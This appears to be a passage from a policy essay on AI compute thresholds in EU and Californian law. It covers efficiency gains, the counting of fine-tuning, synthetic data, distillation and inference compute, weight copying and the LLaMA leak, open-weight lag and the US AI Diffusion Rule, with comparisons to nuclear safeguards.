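MIRI's results table gives a rough comparison of their performance. Among models with reasonably good compute estimates, the first to score 20 on the index has GPT-4's release date, March 2023. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025), GPT-4 was probably also the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B reached 25 but not 30. The first model to reach 30 is almost certainly DeepSeek-V3, based on its listed date of 24 December 2024. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, although it was below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and they were above it.

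The comparison is imperfect because some scores for older models are estimates that the index's publisher does not explain. The table also leaves out many proprietary models because nobody outside the companies knows their compute. One of them, OpenAI's o1, was already available when DeepSeek-V3 was released and would have scored at least 45. DeepSeek-V3 had overtaken large models from earlier in 2024 and previous years, but it had not caught up with the best models.

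The case also shows the risk of measuring progress from a single pair of models. An elevenfold saving in five months would compound to about 300-fold in a year, far above even MIRI's weighted average. One critic of MIRI's post argued that Meta had used a great deal of compute on Llama to make up for inefficient methods. If so, part of the gap came from differences between the two companies and would have existed even if they had trained their models at the same time.

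DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 16 percent more than DeepSeek-V3 and still well below the EU threshold. It scored 65.9 on the same index, roughly double the earlier model's score. Part of the increase probably came from training the model to reason at length before it answers, which shifts some of the computing from training to use. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually, but someone has to notice it first without the help of the threshold, which was meant to flag such models.

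### Access for followers and performance for leaders

Supporters of compute thresholds can defend them while accepting that progress is rapid. Pilz and colleagues divide the consequences of this progress into an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where each developer can reach a higher level with the same spending. Leading developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead.

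Suppose three developers use 2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for each model they train, and a dangerous capability initially requires 2 × 10^26. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the middle developer can reach the capability after 1.3 years and the smallest after 2.6 years. By then the largest can train a model that would have taken 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the two larger developers throughout but would never cover the smallest, even after it reached the capability.

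So the threshold would still identify the leading developer, but it would not stop the capability from spreading. That is acceptable for a reporting rule meant to give a government early warning of what new models can do, but not for a treaty that caps compute to keep a certain capability out of everyone's hands.

Pilz and colleagues combine cheaper hardware and better methods into one measure, the performance a developer gets for its money. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a threshold is set in operations, whatever they cost, so cheaper chips let more developers cross it, while better methods let more developers reach the same capability without crossing it.

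The number of models above the thresholds is rising as well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, assuming the thresholds don't change. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover many models besides the leading ones while still missing some that have a particular capability.

Heim and Pilz call the time before a capability spreads the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the same work. Governments could use this period to prepare defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The drift formula gives a rough estimate of its length. A group with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in 4.2 years if methods improved threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at sixteenfold.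 The length of the period therefore depends heavily on g, which is uncertain.

These calculations assume, as the model does, that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that nobody uses an AI system trained by someone else. But leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which would lengthen the critical period. If a leader publishes its weights, the period ends immediately.

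Leaders also lose their advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a disaster, followers need only reach that level. The leaders' better models may not protect anyone, because defence can be harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a highly capable protein model that cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They accept that overseeing large computing clusters may not be enough for such capabilities.

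Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A general threshold near 10^25 FLOP would not cover such a model, whether or not a fixed amount of compute gains in capability over time.

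### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker draws a harsher conclusion from the same trend in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. She writes that neither American nor European policymakers have justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a higher or lower number. Researchers have already seen some harms in models far below both figures. For instance, larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data.

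Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public ranking of open models, more and more large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. She credits better data and techniques for refining and using models. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so a regulator cannot know where to set the threshold.

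Comparing model sizes overstates the difference in compute, because a small model can be trained on more data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, that is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama model and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much training compute. This weakens Hooker's point but doesn't refute it, since the Llama model still outperformed Falcon with less compute.

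Both models were also trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They show that a given amount of compute can produce very different results, but not that models below the threshold outperform the best models above it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

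That pattern has since weakened. On Ho and colleagues' (2025) scale, OpenAI's o1-mini scores slightly above GPT-4.5, a much larger model that the company released later. o1-mini works through a problem before answering, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute at this stage could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. Epoch AI likewise reports a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

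In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that she raises relevant problems but say she misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which only has to serve as a first filter. They also distinguish progress from evasion, since a developer that cut its compute to escape the rules would get a weaker model if it used the same methods. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

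That reply depends heavily on the change being gradual. Even at threefold a year, the compute needed for a capability falls about 27-fold in three years, and passing or amending a law can take that long. The reply is sound for a threshold that officials revise often and back up with other tests, but weak for a number that stays in a statute or treaty for a decade.

Hooker would keep thresholds but have the number adjust automatically and combine compute with other measures of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes similar proposals and contrasts compute thresholds with those in medicine and aviation, where the link between the measurement and the harm is direct and well established. The paper adds little independent support, because Cohere develops AI models and the paper draws on the essay by Hooker, who led the company's research lab at the time.

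### Drift in nuclear thresholds

Nuclear thresholds also have this problem because what people can do with uranium and plutonium changes, even though the materials' properties do not. A skilled weapon designer needs less material than a beginner, and engineers have found cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

Critics such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted to cut the plutonium figure by a factor of eight, say the IAEA's significant quantities are too high for a state with skilled designers. Their objection resembles Hooker's, since both concern a fixed amount that can yield more than the rule assumes. But theirs applies mostly to the original choice of number, because experienced weapon states already knew how to use less material when the IAEA set its figures.

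Even if the whole factor of eight had built up since 1980, the drift would average only about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold change would take about 50 years. Physics also limits the drift, because even the most skilled designer needs a minimum amount of material. Nobody has identified a comparable minimum for training compute.

Enrichment has improved faster. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, which needed roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit. Modern centrifuges need about 50, a fiftyfold improvement. If all of it had come in the three decades between the diffusion plants of the 1940s and the commercial centrifuge plants of the 1970s, efficiency would have grown about 14 percent a year, or tenfold in about 18 years. Researchers have studied laser enrichment since the 1970s but have not found a method radically cheaper than centrifuges.

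Enriching uranium takes the same amount of work with equipment from any decade, because the formula for that work contains only masses and enrichment levels. In the earlier example, producing a significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment took about 5,400 separative work units. Better centrifuges make each unit cheaper, just as better chips make each operation cheaper, but enrichment has no equivalent of a training method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations.

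More efficient enrichment has still made nuclear control harder, because a centrifuge plant uses much less electricity and space than a diffusion plant and so is easier to hide. A threshold on a building's electricity use, meant to detect secret enrichment, would have become outdated, much as a compute threshold does, but the limits on the uranium itself have remained meaningful.

An error in the IAEA's significant quantities also matters less than an error in a compute threshold. Safeguards cover amounts far below a significant quantity, so a figure that is eight times too high makes inspections less sensitive but leaves the material under the rules. A model below a compute threshold is usually not covered at all, and with a threefold gain each year, the threshold would become eight times too high in less than two years.

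## Deciding which computing counts towards a model's total

An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing which reactor made it, but a model's training compute total depends on how the model was developed and which steps a rule counts. Two developers who trained their models in the same way could report very different totals if they counted different steps.

The EU's AI Act gives only a few examples of computing that counts towards the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, has a much shorter rule. A developer counts the original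 training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that it applies to an earlier model.

| Computing | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 | Counts towards California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data | Yes, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating public training data | No | Not mentioned |
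| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning by another company | Separate one-third rule | Unclear |
| Answering users' questions | No | Not mentioned |

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, that later steps add little to the total, and that developers fine-tune models too often to remeasure them each time. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note disagreement in their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, over whether to count only pre-training or to add later enhancements and the computing used to run the model.

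### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Every rule counts the main pre-training run, but developers also do a good deal of other computing. The Commission lets them leave out safety tests, exploratory experiments run only to learn something, and calculations that the software repeats to save memory. It also accepts estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25.

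Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts many problems, and the training software adjusts its weights to make approaches that succeeded more likely. The Commission's general rule appears to count the computing used for both the attempts and the adjustments, since both contribute to the result. Developers need not count the computing used to train a separate "reward model" that grades the attempts.

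When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning of all kinds typically took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Leaving out fine-tuning made little difference to the total. A year later, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If so, a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half the total.

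Reinforcement learning also helps to explain why more training compute no longer reliably means a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

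Epoch AI attributes the difference to new methods for training models to reason before they answer. It estimates that these methods can cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on later training. OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing for experiments that it needed to apply the methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model.

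The exact totals are uncertain, and the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between tests. The comparison also covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A rule that counted experiments might therefore have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, with the next flagship model probably using more than GPT-4.5.

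Other large models provide similar evidence. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4, but that OpenAI soon retired it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that xAI's methods were worse than its competitors', so Grok 4's results may reflect a difference between companies more than a limit on what compute can do.

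In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord tried to measure what each kind of compute adds, using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On a mathematics test, the o1 model's score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times as much inference (the computing a model uses to answer), but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

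At first, more reinforcement learning could still improve a model without adding much to its total computing, because developers had used so little of it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1 percent of that amount for reinforcement learning. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 9.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24, which is still below the EU's threshold. Ord estimates that this improves the model about as much as letting it use three times as much computing on each answer. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the rules would apply to the model.

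Ord's figures are rough because OpenAI published reinforcement-learning curves for only one family of mathematics tests, and other leading companies mostly keep theirs secret. He supports his estimate by comparing o1, o3 and GPT-5 on other tests, but he had to infer how much training separated o3 from GPT-5.

### Training data written by other models

Developers often train on synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model has generated. Generating it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The cost can still be large. A model with 400 billion parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens uses

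2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose the developer keeps only the best tenth of this text and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model. If it adds only the computing used to generate the text it kept, the total is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission tells developers to count the discarded text too, since they had to generate all of the text to find the best part. That brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

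The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. As worded, the exemption does not depend on who generated the data, so the developer in this example could publish its 10 trillion tokens and subtract 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its total without changing the model. Competitors could then use the data, which would discourage many companies from trying this.

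SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether generating it counts as part of the "original training run". A Californian court might decide that it does. The question could become important if developers spend more on producing good data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier paper by Ord, describes how a developer could let a model think for a long time about mathematical problems, check the solutions and train a new model on the correct ones. The new model could then produce still better data for its successor.

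### A teacher's share

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training of its own. The European Commission does not require developers to count the computing used to train the teacher, but they must count the computing used when the teacher generates private training data for the student.

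An invented example shows how much the total depends on this choice. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then generates 2 trillion tokens for a student model, which takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 2 trillion, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer trains five such students, so one way to divide the teacher's training compute is to assign a fifth of it to each.

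| What the rule counts | Student's total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| That, plus the teacher's writing | 3.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Both, plus a fifth of the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Both, plus all the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student is the same model in every row. The EU's guidelines give the total in the second row if the developer keeps the data private. If the developer later makes five more students and divides the computing used to train the teacher among all ten, each student's total falls to 9.8 × 10^24 and the first five drop back below the threshold.

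Leaving out the teacher's training compute avoids such absurd results, and it does little harm if the rules also cover the teacher. But a developer may keep its teacher for internal research and sell only the students. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so the duties for models with systemic risk might apply to neither the teacher nor the students. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data, and leaves the question open.

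### Changes after the first release

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. A provider must therefore keep adding to the model's total after release. If it trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, sells it for a year and then uses another 2.5 × 10^24 on it, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission.

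When another company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third as much compute as went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and its new provider takes on the corresponding duties. In the example, a second company that added the same 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would use only 31 percent of the original total, so it would not become a provider, even though the resulting model and its total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would be the same.

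The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Llama 3.1 405B used an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25. A company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach it. If the company did not know the original total and could not estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion tokens for this model. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

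Modifications that use far less than a third of a model's original compute can still matter. Technology's Legal Edge reports seeing institutions quickly change the capabilities of openly available models in material ways by fine-tuning them with that little compute and modest amounts of data. It gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a regulator could apply that test to a smaller modification.

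California has no one-third rule. SB 53 counts the computing used for later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the computing from the original training to its own. If it must, a company that spent a few thousand dollars adjusting a model trained with just over 10^26 operations could become a frontier developer. Otherwise, almost no fine-tuning would bring a new company under the law.

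### Computing used to answer questions

Neither the EU nor California adds the computing that a finished model uses to answer its users. Yet developers can often improve answers by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. Ord's earlier paper gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with pre-training, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

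A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would need about 27 times as much inference to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, so a developer could make up for training with a tenth of the threshold without an extreme increase in inference.

The formula works only within limits. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to a threefold to tenfold increase in pre-training, and notes that the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. Extra inference also helps some tasks much more than others, and helps most with problems that have many steps or answers that software can check, such as mathematics and programming.

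Measured cases suggest that the effect of inference compute is large enough to matter. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training on about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. The poster also cites a finding that small models given longer to reason can outperform models fourteen times their size running at standard settings. The DeepSeek comparison does not isolate the effect of inference, because reinforcement learning also improved the model.

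Heim and Koessler anticipated part of the problem in 2024, when they wrote that pre-training might become less important to a model's final capabilities. They estimated that enhancements after pre-training could be worth up to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They proposed leaving these enhancements out of the count, allowing for them when setting the threshold, and testing a model's capabilities with the enhancements in place.

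A regulator can manage to allow for extra inference if it is worth at most a 20-fold increase in training compute. To catch models that could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. By Ord's later range, his example of 10,000 times as much inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much training compute, if the gains continued that far. Allowing for the upper figure would require a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the level at which the Commission expects a model to be general-purpose. Testing models with extra inference is the sounder part of Heim and Koessler's answer, but a compute threshold is supposed to identify which models need those tests.

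Adding inference to the total would create a different problem, because the total would grow as people used the model, even though the model became no more capable. By the two-operations rule, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token takes about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, so 135 billion answers would add about 10^25 operations. Ord objects that a combined threshold would depend on how people use a model, whereas the present rules are meant to identify dangerous models. He suggests a second, lower threshold for models that have had the training they need to benefit from long reasoning, and concedes that this would make the rules more complicated.

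Caparelli Piochi would instead have providers declare the largest amount of reasoning a user can request for one answer, and run safety tests at that setting. This avoids counting ordinary use. It suits companies that run models on their own servers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot limit how much computing other people use.

### Whether inference still needs many chips

Supporters of compute controls can reply that heavy inference also requires hardware. Under Ord's scenario, a thief who steals a model's weights still has to pay for the computing that makes it perform well, so controlling chips becomes more important and controlling weights somewhat less so. *Scaling inference* similarly argues that terrorists with a stolen model would struggle to afford much output, and that a country with more chips could outcompete a rival with the same model.

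The strength of this reply depends on how many questions someone needs to answer. If the model in the previous example used 10,000 times as much inference for one answer, it would need 7.4 × 10^17 operations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second could do that in about half an hour. A million such answers a day would take more than 21,000 chips running continuously. Both the time and the number of chips would be higher in practice, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but a million answers would still take far more computing than one.

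Chip controls could therefore limit a company or an army that wanted to use an enhanced model on a large scale, but they would do little to stop someone who needed only a few very good answers, for example about how to make a biological weapon. Ord accepts this and says inference scaling may make such misuse easier, because more models could reach the necessary level. Large inference workloads are also easier than training to divide among several data centres, which would make them harder to find.

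The reply supports limits on who can obtain chips, or records of who rents them, but it does little to support a threshold in FLOP. It does not help an official decide whether a model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations belongs under the same rules as one trained with 10^25.

### Mixing and dilution

Uranium can have a complicated history too, because plants blend batches of different enrichment. Suppose someone mixes 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, with about 550 kg of natural uranium, which contains nearly 4 kg. The result is roughly 580 kg at 5 percent. An inspector who measures the mixture's mass and enrichment can still calculate that it contains about 29 kg of uranium-235.

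The IAEA's rules also account for the dilution. The original 25 kg was one significant quantity, but the 29 kg in the mixture is less than half of one, because the figure for uranium below 20 percent enrichment is 75 kg. That is reasonable, since anyone who wanted a bomb would have to enrich the mixture again. Chemical rules can use the same approach. Ten tonnes of a solution that is 20 percent thiodiglycol contain 2 tonnes of the chemical, regardless of who mixed it or what they started with.

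Nobody can work out a model's total training compute from its finished weights, and even good records do not settle how to count training that two models share. Some developers merge the weights of two models into one, and the Commission requires them to include the training of both. For example, if both models began as copies of one trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and each then received another 10^24, the merged model's total is 6.5 × 10^24 if the shared training counts once and 1.1 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Counting it once seems more sensible because it happened only once, but the guidelines do not state this explicitly.

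Distillation differs from blending uranium because a teacher model can train any number of students without being used up, much as people can copy finished weights. A kilogram of uranium-235 that goes into one batch is no longer available for another, so the amounts in all the batches add up to what the plant started with. The teacher's training compute doesn't divide among its students in this way, so any share that a rule counts towards a student's total is a convention.

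The nearest counterpart to pure content would be effective compute, the amount of computing a standard method would need to match the model's performance. In principle, it would count what a student model learned from its teacher without anyone having to trace the teacher's history. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. It also could not be measured until the model was finished and could be tested, and the same model could have different values for mathematics and biology.

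For distilled models, Caparelli Piochi suggests that developers disclose where a model came from, including any "teacher" model whose outputs it was trained on. A regulator could then examine the "student" model because its teacher was highly capable, whatever the student's own compute total. An auditor could check the disclosure against the developer's records, but there is no material to weigh as a separate check, so a developer could hide a teacher by falsifying only those records.

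## Allowing for weights that can be copied

However a rule counts the computing behind a model, someone who copies the finished weights performs none of it. This is a serious problem for the nuclear comparison, and the argument runs in four steps:

1. Unlike a supplier of plutonium, a developer who hands over weights still has them, and the recipient can pass them on too.
2. The amount of plutonium in the world therefore limits how many people can have enough for a bomb. No such limit applies to a model once one copy exists.
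3. A compute threshold applies to production. People who receive a copy never cross it, so the threshold affects who makes a model first but not who ends up holding it.
4. Nobody can reliably find and delete every copy, so a release is permanent.

The third step is a little too strong. A law can require the first developer to guard the weights, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. As long as the guarding works, a production threshold affects who holds the model.

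### What copying takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of 10^12 bytes, or 1 TB. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^10 bits per second) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Training such a model with 10^26 FLOP would take 29,000 of the chips in the earlier examples 100 days, nearly 11,000 times as long as the copy described above. Copying the weights over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, and a thief with access to the building could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive.

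A stock-taking can show that plutonium is missing, but it would not show that someone has stolen a model's weights by copying them, because the data centre still holds the originals. Its staff therefore have to catch the copy as it leaves.

Each additional holder of the weights also adds more risk than an additional holder of plutonium would. Suppose ten sites each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of being robbed of everything they hold. If the sites split a stock of plutonium equally, each theft takes a tenth of it. But a single theft is enough to take the whole model if every site has a copy of the weights, and the chance of at least one theft is 18 percent within a year and 64 percent within five years.

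### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had trained the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, on 2,048 A100 chips for about three weeks. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 130 GB, which a 100 megabit per second home connection can download in about three hours.

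Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating, and within two weeks programmers were running the smallest version on laptops. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Training the largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, so it would have fallen below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds had they existed then. The leak is good evidence that nobody can reverse a release, but much weaker evidence that releases are dangerous, because LLaMA was far less capable than current models and nobody has traced a disaster to it.

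### Chips needed to run a copy

A copied model still needs chips to run, as does a model that reasons for longer, so a government that controls chips keeps some control over the copies. How much control it keeps depends on what whoever holds a copy wants to do with it.

Holding the trillion-parameter model in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 GB each (1,000 / 80 = 12.5). In practice the holder would want a few more, because the text the model is processing also takes up memory. Serving the public takes far more. If 10 million people each ask for ten 1,000-token answers a day, the model has to produce 10^11 tokens a day. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is about 2.3 × 10^18 operations per second.

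| Task | Chips | Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | About $140 million in total |
| Holding one running copy | 13 | $26 an hour |
| Serving 10 million users | 5,800 | About $12,000 an hour |

The last row assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Generating text is usually less efficient. At a quarter of that speed, the service would need about 23,000 chips, nearly as many as training did.

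Chip controls could therefore stop someone with stolen weights from opening a rival service, or restrain a government that wanted to use the model to read a whole population's messages, but they would do little to stop a small group that needed only one copy. At the speed assumed in the table, one copy running on 13 chips could produce up to 225,000 answers a day, and renting those chips for a week would cost about $4,400. A limit of 790 chips per owner would prevent anyone from completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP within ten years, but each owner could still run 60 copies.

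Copying therefore matters most where one or a few running copies could do the harm. One example, which the US government gave when it first proposed to control weights, is a model that provides protocols and troubleshooting to people who lack the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that finds flaws in widely used software may be another, because an attacker needs to find a flaw only once.

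Fewer than thirteen chips can also be enough. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the requirement to seven, with some loss of accuracy. Some models can run without AI chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so at one byte per parameter a computer has to read about 37 GB of weights per token. A server with enough ordinary memory for the whole file, reading 400 GB per second, could write almost 11 tokens a second. That is too slow for a business, but one person willing to wait could use it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free tools already run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware, outside the cloud services where a provider might notice misuse.

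### How far open-weight models lag

Most people who hold a capable model got it without stealing it, because many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These "open-weight" models are not far behind the closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI compared the two using an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average. The gap averages 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, which is too close to the new one to show whether the gap is widening.

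The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The overall figure may also understate the lag if developers tune open models to public benchmarks.

The open developers trained their own models, so the lag mainly measures how quickly followers catch up. Copying makes a follower's success matter more than that of a state that learns to make plutonium, which adds only one producer. Once a follower publishes a model, everyone with enough memory to run it can have it, including groups that could never have trained it.

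Those followers can stay below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little over half the EU's threshold. It scores about 148 on the index. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released six months earlier, scores about 147. Training it took perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. If the figure is roughly right, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok 4 while a similarly capable model was free to download.

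### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States tried to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates exports for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It expanded existing controls on chips and added a new one on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

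The control on weights began at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in American state laws, but it still applied after training ended. Developers needed authorisation to send the weights to many countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export them, though not to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Jenner & Block calls the restrictions the first of their kind.

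To close several ways around the rule, BIS (2025) extended the control to weights produced abroad with advanced chips that fall under American export law, and to weights modified by fine-tuning or compression. A cloud company that helped certain foreign customers train a model covered by the control was supposed to ask whether they meant to export it. BIS (2025) gave the weights' "digital nature" as the reason for concern.

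BIS set a yearly allowance for chips but not for weights. Under one exception, a supplier could send a single recipient chips with a total performance of up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s each year, enough to run about 130 copies of the trillion-parameter model. It is hard to see how an allowance for weights could work, since a recipient with one complete file can make as many copies as it wants.

The rule did not apply to open-weight models, however much compute their developers had used. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if training them had taken more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to give a buyer in China one copy of a controlled model, but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including that buyer.

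The exemptions had some logic, because controlling a closed model is of little use if a better one is free to download. American export law already makes an exception for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects to constitutional values of free access to information. But the exemptions also meant that the control could preserve only a temporary lead. If officials had measured power by Epoch AI's index, a frontier model would have stayed controlled for only about four months on average.

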